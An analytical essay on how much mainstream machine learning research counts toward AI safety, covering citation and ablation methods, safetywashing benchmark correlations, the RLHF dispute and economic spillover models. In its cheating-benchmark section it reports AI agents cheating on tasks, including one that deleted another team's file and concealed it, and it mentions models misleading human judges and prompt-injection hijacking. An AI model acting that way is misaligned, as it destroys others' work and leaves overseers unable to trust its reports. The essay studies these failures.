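Citations could supply some evidence. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which collected about 360 papers and reports that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, noted that ordinary citation counts are not enough, because what matters is whether safety papers cite a work. Its compilers lacked the time and expertise to trace those citations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) has since mapped the links among 6,442 papers at twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of the links stay within either safety or ethics. A similar map of references from safety papers to the rest of machine learning looks feasible.

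Such a map would rightly give little credit to earlier work that safety researchers had overlooked and reinvented. But it would give a paper cited out of politeness as much credit as an essential one. Models and software would be harder to trace, since people often use them without citing a paper. The choice of what to collect can also distort the results. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which tries to trace research directions back to the people who started them, cautions that its counts reflect how much material it gathered.

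One of the database's compilers wanted to drop some academic papers on robustness because people would have written them even if nobody had cared about the safety of transformative AI. A machine learning researcher with a paper in the collection agreed that similar work would probably have appeared within three years, but replied that most papers from well-known safety groups would fail the same test. Because a relevance weight is a ratio between mainstream and safety research, if mainstream papers get credit only for the time they saved, papers by safety researchers should too.

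Expert ratings could take replaceability into account. Andrew Critch, who works on existential risk from AI, scored ten research areas by how much further contributions would help prevent it. Interpretability and accountability in machine learning got 8 out of 10 each, fairness got 6, and preference learning and robustness to unfamiliar situations got 1 each. Agent foundations, which safety researchers largely developed themselves, got 3. By these scores, some mainstream work is worth more than some direct effort, which a flat 80% discount rules out. However, Critch calls the scores entirely subjective and made them with almost no deference to other researchers.

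Asking more raters a more precise question would help. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security asked specialists whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances in each research area, and multiplied the answers by ratings of importance. It asked about future spending, but a similar survey could cover the past. For a safety result such as the first successful audit of a model with a hidden objective, specialists could estimate how much later it would have come without each of the tools it used. If their estimates differed by a factor of ten, that would at least show that any one person's figure deserves little trust.

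The most direct evidence would come from ablation, which in machine learning means removing one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Researchers could repeat a safety project with a borrowed tool replaced by the next best option, and measure the loss in time or accuracy. Two past cases come close to this. RLHF worked without PPO, so PPO was not essential. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, only the team without access to the model's weights and training data failed, but four teams are too few to estimate the size of the difference. AI agents can now carry out many research tasks, so it should be possible to run the same project dozens of times with and without a given tool. Ablation would still miss the influence of ideas such as inverse reinforcement learning, because researchers who know an idea can't work as if they didn't.

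## What if the same work also makes AI more capable?

A relevance weight like Leech's includes only what mainstream research contributes to safety and leaves out its other effects. Most machine learning research also makes AI more capable, usually on purpose. If this brings dangerous systems closer, safety researchers have less time to prepare. Research that helps safety a little and capabilities a lot could therefore make the world less safe overall.

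The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in 2002. He argued that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, but they can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that reduce the danger. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for funders and governments. They recommended advancing technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against it, or replace it with something less risky.

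For a research project, the question is whether it helps safety more than it hastens the danger:

net weight = w − c.

Here w is the gross relevance weight, and c, in the same units, is how much the work harms safety by speeding up AI capabilities.

With illustrative values, Leech's model gave 90,000 academics a weight (w) of 0.12% each, making them worth 108 safety researchers. If c is 0.05%, the net weight is 0.07% and they are worth 63. If c is 0.2%, the net weight is −0.08%, and a year of their work cancels out a year of work by 72 safety researchers. Because w is so small, even a very small c can make the net weight negative.

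One way to estimate c is to count lost research time. If dangerous AI arrives a day earlier, 600 technical safety researchers lose 600/365, or about 1.6, person-years of work. A year of academic research worth 108 person-years would then break even if it brought dangerous AI forward by 66 days. But the lost days come just before dangerous AI arrives, when the field may be larger. With 3,000 researchers, the break-even point falls to 13 days. Nobody knows how many days sooner a year of academic research brings dangerous AI, and this estimate leaves out other uses of the time, such as passing laws. The loss also varies between projects, because a cheaper way to train large models adds a great deal to capabilities, while a control that exposes faulty probes adds almost nothing.

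### Safetywashing

Safety and capability are hard to separate even in the tests researchers use to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise the better scores as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics problems, medical exams and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. For model i, the capabilities score is

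score_i = v₁b_i1 + v₂b_i2 + … + v₁₂b_i12,

where each b is a rescaled benchmark score and each v is the weight on that benchmark. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It captured 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant.

Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with benchmark scores set so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that both measures put the models in the same order, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

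| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
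| RMS calibration error | Is as accurate as it is confident | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks found by automated search | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Overall, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

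Calibration shows how the choice of measure can mislead. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(a − q)²] + E[a(1 − a)],

where q is the model's confidence, a is how often it is right at that level of confidence, and E means the average. The first part is calibration error, but the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time. Its score is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Another is always 80% confident but right 95% of the time, so its score is 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. The second model's score is three times better, although only the first is well calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which uses only the first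 part.

Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability, and look for safety properties that do not simply rise with it. They say developers should claim progress on safety only when they have improved it relative to capability. They also advise safety researchers to leave aside problems that larger models will probably solve, and to work on those that will remain.

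The correlations are limited evidence. With 26 models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 20 percentage points when the true value is zero, so a result of 40% is barely distinguishable from no relationship. The correlations also don't show what caused the improvement. Companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most safety training, so scores might rise with capability because of dedicated safety work. This objection is weaker for some tests, because the base models had no safety training and their correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

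A test can also be closely tied to capability when the correlation is negative. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers reversed the scores because knowing less is safer. More capable models therefore tend to score worse on it, and its scores track capability about as closely as QuALITY's do.

### Two readings of a high correlation

A safety score that rises with capability may measure a property that matters for safety and that larger models acquire as a by-product. In that case, capabilities researchers deserve credit for the improvement, and dedicated work on that property adds little. Alternatively, the score may measure only capability, in which case capabilities researchers have done nothing for safety by raising it.

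The statistics are consistent with both readings, so choosing between them requires looking at what each test measures. ETHICS mostly tests whether a model can recognise that something is wrong. This helps only if the model acts on that knowledge, and more capable models tended to do worse on the two tests of behaviour, MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy. The second reading therefore seems closer for ETHICS. The first seems more plausible for avoiding misconceptions, since people who rely on a model benefit when it makes fewer false statements, whatever the reason.

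On either reading, a safety researcher should work on something else, unless the property matters and improves with capability, but too slowly to be good enough by the time people need it.

Direct effort needs the same scrutiny. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which research counts as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even if the same paper would have been considered ordinary capabilities research had other people written it. A headcount of safety organisations includes all such work at full weight.

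### The dispute over human-feedback training

RLHF is the best-known case of safety teams producing something commercially valuable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends the decision to develop it, mainly by arguing that researchers cannot work productively on the harder problems of alignment until they have tried the basic solutions. Once RLHF works, they can study where it fails, for example when a model learns to mislead the people who judge it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other, also rely on learning from expensive human judgements.

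Critics think the harm was larger. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, a record for a consumer application. One critic attributed most of its success to RLHF and compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that two other things mattered more: the free, simple chat interface and the public's surprise at how good language models had already become. He thought training the model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

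Two natural comparisons did not settle this. OpenAI trained one model on highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, although the two models may have differed in other ways. The critic instead cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a product without RLHF, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Someone also replied that the problem was poor training in general, because Sydney repeated itself more than some older models without RLHF.

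When the two sides gave numbers, they were closer than they had seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, making $10 billion 2 to 5% of the total, a share Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the critic expected more of the new money to go directly into AGI.

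With 600 technical safety researchers, each lost week amounts to about 12 person-years of work. Christiano's range comes to between 12 and 46 person-years, and the critic's to between 92 and 185. The highest figure, 185, is about 5% of the roughly 3,500 person-years of technical safety research to date. So even if RLHF was wholly responsible for ChatGPT, its benefit to safety would outweigh the lost time if it was worth more than 5% of that research. This seems plausible, given how many later methods build on it. If the field is five times as large when the weeks are lost, the threshold rises to about 26%, which is much harder to meet. The calculation also leaves out the critic's other big worry, that ChatGPT drew Google and Microsoft into a race and made regulation harder.

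Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety teams achieved nothing, and if not, they were responsible for the damage. Christiano answered that timing matters and that the harms have to be compared with the benefits. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, the safety teams get credit for two years of benefits and blame for two years of harms. The fact that others would have developed it reduces both, but doesn't determine which is larger.

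Christiano does not defend all RLHF research, and thinks it needs an argument that it addresses important failures. The MT-Bench result supports his caution, because it suggests a model can get better at pleasing people just by becoming more capable.

### Does good behaviour come with capability?

The models in *Safetywashing* are now far behind the best available. Ma, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) covered seven newer models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, and still considered it unclear whether gains in capability had brought matching gains in safety.

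The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, allows a more current test. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

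The rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is also much less capable than Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Flash 12 points below Gemini 4 Argon, which trails the current leaders. But the two models also come from different companies and were trained differently, so comparing them doesn't show that more capable models behave better.

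It is fairer to compare models of similar capability. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (2026) combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The scores below are from its current version, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Capability index | Cheating rate |
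|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Ranked first | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | 1.1% |

Capability and cheating are almost uncorrelated across the five models, with a rank correlation of about 5%. Astra and Neon are one point apart in capability, but Neon cheated ten times as often. Sol is the least capable and cheated less than every model except Astra. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the cheating rates are uncertain (for Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2 to 7.8%). Models from the same developer have similar rates, so within this group the developer is a better guide to cheating than capability is.

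Newer models often cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But companies change their training methods between releases as well as making models more capable, so either change could explain the improvement.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked during its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including alignment training, "and not just raw capability". The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, each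 over 475 runs. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the newer models show no clear improvement. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model used to detect cheating may miss some.

Good behaviour also consists of several traits. Gray Swan also tests whether attackers can hijack an agent with instructions hidden in ordinary content. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time, although it scored only 50 on the capability index in October.

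Greater capability therefore does not seem to lower cheating rates automatically, and developers probably have to work to keep them low. But the people doing that work may not be safety researchers. Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent cheating, because customers do not want an agent that deletes a colleague's files without telling anyone. The published rates cannot show how much of OpenAI's lead came from its safety staff and how much from ordinary product development.

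## How do economists handle spillovers when they measure research returns?

Economists have spent decades trying to separate the benefits of a field's own research from the benefits of research it borrows from other fields. A drug company uses university biology and a chip maker uses materials science, and neither pays for most of what it learns. In 1979, the economist Zvi Griliches proposed a way to include this borrowed knowledge in estimates of research returns.

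### The spillover pool

Griliches treated the outside knowledge available to a firm or field as a pool. Its size is the sum of everyone else's research stocks, each multiplied by how close that research is to the borrower's own. For a field i,

S_i = Σ w_ij K_j,

where the sum runs over every other field j, K_j is the research stock of field j, and w_ij is the closeness weight. Effective effort in AI safety has much the same form, since it adds mainstream work multiplied by a relevance weight to direct effort.

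Adam Jaffe supplied a practical measure of closeness in 1986. For each firm, Jaffe listed the share of its patents in each class of technology, and then compared the lists:

w_ij = (F_i · F_j) / (‖F_i‖ ‖F_j‖).

F_i is firm i's list of shares. The weight is 1 if two firms have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no classes in common.

Suppose there are only two fields and two topics. The small field has a stock of 1,000 person-years and does 80% of its work on topic A and 20% on topic B. The large field has 10,000 person-years and does 20% of its work on topic A and 80% on topic B. The closeness weight is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, so the small field can draw on a pool of about 4,700 person-years and the large field on about 470.

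These are amounts of research that might be useful. To find out how useful it was, economists estimate an equation such as

ln Y_i = a + β ln K_i + γ ln S_i,

where Y_i is the field's output, β is the percentage gain from 1% more of its own research, and γ is the gain from a 1% larger pool. The value of one more unit of field j's research, relative to one more unit of field i's own, is then

w_ij × (γ/β) × (K_i/S_i).

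If β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, an extra person-year in the large field is worth 0.47 × 0.5 × 1,000/4,700, or 5% of an extra person-year in the small one. This relevance weight of 5% is far below the closeness weight of 47%. Measuring how much the topics of machine learning and safety papers overlap would give only w_ij, and the rest would still have to be estimated from results.

Jaffe found that firms whose neighbours did a lot of research got more patents per dollar of their own research spending, and that firms doing plenty of research themselves gained the most. But firms that did little lost out overall, because their neighbours were often also their competitors. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects by measuring other firms' research in two ways, one weighted by how similar their technology was and the other by how much their markets overlapped.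 They used changes in tax incentives for research to estimate causal effects. The gains from technology spillovers outweighed the losses from rivals taking each other's business, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. In principle, researchers could use the same approach to estimate the safety benefits of machine learning research separately from the harm of faster capabilities.

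Jaffe's measure treats closeness as the same in both directions, but AI safety researchers take far more from machine learning than they give back. Citations can capture a one-way flow, and Ernest Liu and Song Ma have used them to model spillovers across a network of fields. Similarity of topic can also mislead. In 1996 it would have given research on the visual system almost no weight for the safety of language models, although sparse autoencoders came from that research. It would give a high weight to the thousands of papers on tiny changes to images, which helped safety much less than one would expect from their number.

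### Evidence from medical grants

Neighbouring fields can also grow together without helping each other. When a discovery makes an area look promising, governments and companies both invest in it, so company patents would tend to follow public funding even if the funding achieved nothing. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019) by using the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for more than a quarter of American medical research.

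Around 180 NIH committees, each covering a scientific topic such as cell signalling, score and rank grant applications. Separate institutes, each covering an area such as cancer, then fund applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Because each application is ranked against others in its own committee, two equally good applications from different committees can fall on opposite sides of the funding cutoff.

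Azoulay and colleagues treated success as a coin toss for the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff. Suppose ten cancer applications near the cutoff ask for $2 million each, five of them on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology. On average, each area would win 2.5 grants, worth $5 million. If cell signalling wins two and tumour physiology wins three, cell signalling gets $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology gets a windfall of $1 million. This luck shouldn't depend on how promising an area is, and an area's windfall in one year did not predict its total funding in the year before or after. If areas with windfalls later led to more patents, the money was probably the reason.

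To count the patents, the researchers found the publications that acknowledged each grant. They then found other publications on similar subjects and counted the company patents that cited any of them. The total includes patents that had no link to NIH funding, so it would not have risen if public grants had merely replaced research that companies would have paid for anyway.

In a study of 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005, an extra $10 million for a research area led to an estimated 2.7 more company patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.4 and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.4. A comparison using all changes in funding, not just those due to luck, gave a more precise estimate of 3.6 patents, but this method is more prone to bias.

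The funding often led to patents outside the disease it was meant for. The same $10 million led to 1.4 more patents in the funded disease area and 2.2 in other areas. These are separate estimates and do not add up to 2.7, but taken by themselves they put about 60% of the gain outside the funded disease. For example, the National Cancer Institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that turns out to help research on ageing. Earlier studies that looked only at the funded disease would have missed more than half of the results.

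The result also depends on how researchers assign credit. A patent cites 14 publications on average, often from several research areas. If a patent draws on N areas, each can receive 1/N of the credit, which makes sense if the areas could have substituted for one another. If the patent needed all of them, each arguably deserves full credit. $10 million bought 2.5 patents that directly cited NIH-funded work under shared credit, and 18.4 under full credit. For the wider group of related patents, the figures were 3.2 and 446. Azoulay and colleagues preferred shared credit because it is hard to believe that every piece of related knowledge was essential.

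Anyone estimating a relevance weight for machine learning has to make the same choice. An audit of a language model may use an open-weight model, a software library, a probe and a sparse autoencoder. If each was essential and gets full credit, the total will be four audits instead of one.

Time lags also make returns hard to measure. Fifteen years after funding, more than 60% of grants from the institute for allergy and infectious diseases had produced research that a patent cited, compared with 20% of grants from the mental health institute. Azoulay and colleagues therefore did not fix a lag in advance. A study of AI safety with a five-year window would have missed the value of sparse coding.

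### Whose research counts?

Economists also have to decide whose work belongs in the total, and the choice can change their results a great deal. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort was rising substantially across a range of industries while research productivity fell sharply. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / research effort.

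Research effort here is usually a year's research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) detail the alternative measures in the working paper.

The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density grew at a roughly constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. This estimate depends on which companies and projects are counted, because companies like IBM and Samsung do a lot of research unrelated to chip density.

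For the narrow measure, Bloom and colleagues multiplied each company's research spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. That share is in effect a relevance weight, and at Intel it fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The broad measure counted all research at specialised chip companies and gave half weight to research at conglomerates and some newer firms.

| Case | Research counted | Rise in yearly effort | Change in research productivity |
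|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Baseline | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Chips | Narrow | 8-fold | Fell 8-fold |
| Chips | Broad | 26-fold | Fell 26-fold |
| Chips | Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | Fell 347-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Seeds only | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn | Seeds and crop protection | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Seeds only | 10.6-fold | Fell 3.8-fold |
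| Cotton | Seeds and crop protection | 1.7-fold | Rose about 1.7-fold |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | All publications | 3.5-fold | Fell 1.2-fold |
| Cancer | Clinical trials only | 14.1-fold | Fell 4.8-fold |

The figure for Intel is so high because in 1971 the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research. Anyone who judged the industry's early research by Intel alone, because it later became famous, would think that hardly anybody had been working on chips. Counts of AI safety effort risk a similar underestimate when they start from a list of organisations that are prominent today.

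For cotton, the choice of which research to count reverses the result. Counting only research on better seeds, research productivity falls. Including research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides, makes it rise by 1.3% a year, because crop-protection research was already large in 1969 and grew more slowly. For corn, including crop-protection research reduces the measured rise in research from 23-fold to 5.3-fold, so crop-protection research must have started at least four times as large as seed research, unless it later shrank. Counting more research can lower or raise measured research growth, depending on whether the added research grew more slowly or faster than the research already counted.

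The boundary therefore also affects any estimate of how much progress extra effort brings. If returns are logarithmic, progress on chips can be counted in doublings of density. Effort doubled about every 10 years on the baseline measure, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. On the narrow measure it came with about seven, and on the broad measure with about four and a half. The estimated return to a doubling of effort is about 60% higher on the narrow measure than on the broad one, even though the chips are the same.

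### Flows and outside help

These figures for effort are yearly flows, but the spillover pool and the k/E formula for one more unit of effort both use stocks. The yearly flow of chip research rose 18-fold, and the stock would have risen by the same factor if effort had always grown at its later rate. If research had instead begun from nothing in 1971, the total at the end of 2014 would be about 260 times the first year's work. In a formula that needs a stock, the 18-fold figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

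None of the measures includes everything that contributed to progress. A discovery in another branch of materials science might improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. Bloom and colleagues argue that their result still holds, because outside help would make measured productivity rise and they found that it fell.

A little algebra shows when this is right. Let R be a field's own yearly effort, M the outside help measured in the same units, and α the growth that each unit brings. Then

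growth = α(R + M)

measured productivity = α(1 + M/R).

If M grows in proportion to R, productivity looks higher than it is throughout, but the trend doesn't change. If M grows faster than R, the measured decline in productivity is smaller than the true decline.

Bloom and colleagues note one exception, which is that outside help might have been larger at the start of the period than at the end. If other fields had supplied half of the progress in chips in 1971 and none in 2014, the productivity of the chip companies' own research would have fallen ninefold instead of 18-fold. To explain the whole decline, outside research would have had to contribute at least 17 times as much as the companies' own research in 1971, and its contribution would have had to shrink steadily after that. Bloom and colleagues knew of no evidence that spillovers had shrunk, and a change that large is hard to believe.

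The timing is probably reversed in AI safety. Capable open-weight models and AI research assistants are recent, so outside help may well have grown faster than the field. Safety researchers would then seem to be getting more productive even if their own methods had not improved.

A common objection to the evidence on falling productivity is that researchers' aims have changed. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, accepts that crop scientists also work on drought and pests. But it calculates that the share of corn research aimed at yields would need to have fallen by 83 to 95% to explain the decline in productivity, which it considers implausible. Shifts of that size are more plausible in machine learning, where safety's share of conference papers has risen so steeply since 2019 that a single relevance weight for the whole period would be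 a poor approximation.

The essay also describes a 2020 master's thesis by Besiroglu that applied the same approach to machine learning. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different people publishing on a topic and progress by scores on standard benchmarks, 56 of them in computer vision alone. The number of computer vision researchers rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up, and the pattern was similar in language processing. The thesis predates the recent surge in AI capabilities, and its benchmarks measured ability, not safety, so it provides little evidence about returns to safety research.

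### Ideas or growth?

The choice of firms is also central to a newer dispute about the same evidence. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched US patents to government records on almost all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Earlier researchers had often used only companies listed on the stock market, because those companies publish their accounts.

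Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell among listed companies but rose across firms of all kinds. The wider ratio covers only firms in the government's research surveys, which lean towards large manufacturers. But Fort and colleagues also tried broader measures of research effort, including the wages firms paid at laboratories and technical offices, and the percentage gain in patents from 1% more effort was generally steady or rising on those measures too. When they measured effort by research spending, the gain rose from 0.26% to 0.48%, so a firm that doubled its spending would be expected to get about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more at the end. Fort and colleagues caution that these relationships are not necessarily causal.

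Part of the explanation is that a fixed group of firms can look less and less inventive simply because more of the inventing happens elsewhere. Listed companies' share of domestic patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, those that differ most from earlier patents and most resemble later ones, fell from 73% to 12%.

Similarly, known safety organisations and funders account for a shrinking share of AI safety conference papers. A study that measured productivity only through those organisations would miss a growing share of the field's results.

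The patents of listed companies may also have improved as their number fell relative to spending. Output per research dollar rose among listed companies as well as in the wider group when measured by citations from other firms or by breakthroughs. But patents don't cover ideas that firms keep secret, which might include the most important ones.

Fort's group disagrees with Bloom and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. Bloom's group defined an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and wrote in 2017 that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort's group counts patents, and agrees that research spending has roughly tripled since 1977 without faster growth. They attribute the problem to other things that affect growth after firms have had their ideas. For example, they suggest that firms may now gain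 less from each other's ideas.

AI safety research could show the same split between ideas and results. The number of safety papers per researcher might rise while each paper does less to make deployed systems safe, perhaps because companies do not adopt the methods. Counting papers would then mismeasure returns even if the count included every researcher's work.

### Borrowing an estimate for AI safety

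The NIH study covered 17 institutes. Suppose they were of similar size and that the 2.2 extra patents outside the funded area were spread evenly over the other 16. Each would gain about 0.14 patents, compared with 1.4 in the funded area. A dollar spent on one disease would then do about 10% as much for another disease as a dollar spent on it directly. This estimate comes from medicine and may not apply to machine learning.

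A relevance weight of 10% would make 90,000 AI academics equivalent to about 9,000 safety researchers. Leech's model, with illustrative values, made them equivalent to 108. The gap shows how little the medical figure can settle. Diseases share the same underlying biology, and a company that finds a treatment has a strong incentive to develop it, whichever institute paid for the early work. Much of machine learning has no such close connection to keeping advanced AI under control. Patent counts also can't be negative, so they can't reflect the harm that research can do by bringing dangerous AI closer.

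The medical evidence is more useful against the opposite assumption, that work outside a field contributes almost nothing to it. Most of the gain from NIH funding seems to have gone to diseases other than the ones the money was meant for, even though each institute funded research for its own purposes. This makes a large spillover into AI safety plausible, but it doesn't show that one exists.

Economists' methods apply to AI safety better than their numbers do, but even the methods require things that AI safety lacks. Estimating β and γ would require an agreed measure of safety progress to replace Y, and papers and benchmark scores are both poor candidates. Funding cutoffs could provide the near-random variation, since funders of AI research also reject applications that narrowly miss the cutoff. But the NIH study used more than 150,000 grants, and its main estimate was still barely distinguishable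 from zero. In the conference data on AI safety, the most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in only 120 papers.

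## Does mainstream work lower the value of one more safety researcher?

If returns are logarithmic and only direct safety research contributes, one more person-year of it adds k/D of progress, where D is the stock of direct effort and k measures how tractable the problem is. Adding mainstream effort, M, can lower that figure, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on whether mainstream researchers do the same work as safety researchers or different work that safety researchers rely on.

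### When mainstream researchers do the same job

Suppose mainstream work can replace direct work at a relevance weight of w. Effective effort is then D + wM, and

progress = k ln(D + wM).

The marginal return to direct effort is the derivative with respect to D:

k / (D + wM) = (k/D) × D/(D + wM).

The corrected figure is the naive figure, k/D, multiplied by the direct share of effective effort. The table applies this correction to the stock of roughly 3,500 person-years of technical safety research, assuming that each doubling of the total solves 10% of the problem. The last column uses the scale on which a tenfold difference is worth two points.

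| Mainstream effort after weighting | Direct share | Solved by one more person-year | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0041% | 0 |
| Three sevenths of direct effort | 0.7 | 0.0029% | −0.3 |
| Equal to direct effort | 0.5 | 0.0021% | −0.6 |
| Ten times direct effort | 0.09 | 0.0004% | −2.1 |

Shlegeris's guess that the safety community contributes 70% of the value matches the second row, and Leech's model with illustrative inputs comes close to the third. Neither estimate lowers the score by even one point, and 80,000 Hours considers a gap of 3 points or less a close call. Lowering the score by 4 points would require mainstream effort worth 99 times the direct effort, or about 350,000 person-years. Even at the 10% weight borrowed from medicine, 90,000 academics would need 38 years to contribute that much.

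D and M are stocks of accumulated effort, so a share calculated from this year's staff can be misleading. There are 604 technical safety staff, and academics contribute the equivalent of another 108 safety researchers, so the direct share of this year's effort is 85%. But if direct effort has grown by 21% a year and academic work by only 10%, the stocks are about 3,500 and 1,200 person-years, and the direct share falls to 75%.

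Mainstream work plausibly substitutes for safety work in trying to stop AI agents from cheating. A company's product engineers and its safety staff may both train an agent not to delete a colleague's files. Once the engineers have fixed the common failures, the next safety researcher has to start on rarer ones.

### When safety researchers need the mainstream work

Other mainstream work is more like an ingredient. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

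E = (αD^ρ + (1−α)M^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight on direct effort and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is 1, E is αD + (1−α)M, which is the earlier model with w = (1−α)/α. If progress is k ln E, differentiating with respect to D gives

marginal return = (k/D) × αD^ρ / (αD^ρ + (1−α)M^ρ).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by αD^ρ leaves M in only one place:

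marginal return = (k/D) / (1 + ((1−α)/α)(M/D)^ρ).

If ρ is above zero, more mainstream work raises (M/D)^ρ, which lowers the return to direct effort. If ρ is zero, (M/D)^ρ is 1 whatever M is, so the return stays at αk/D. If ρ is below zero, more mainstream work lowers (M/D)^ρ, which raises the return. The table gives the return as a multiple of k/D when α is one half.

| ρ | M = D | M = 10D | M = 100D |
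|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

No entry is above 1, so for a given k, the value of one more researcher is at most k/D. Even when safety researchers depend heavily on mainstream work, an abundance of it only raises that value back towards the naive figure.

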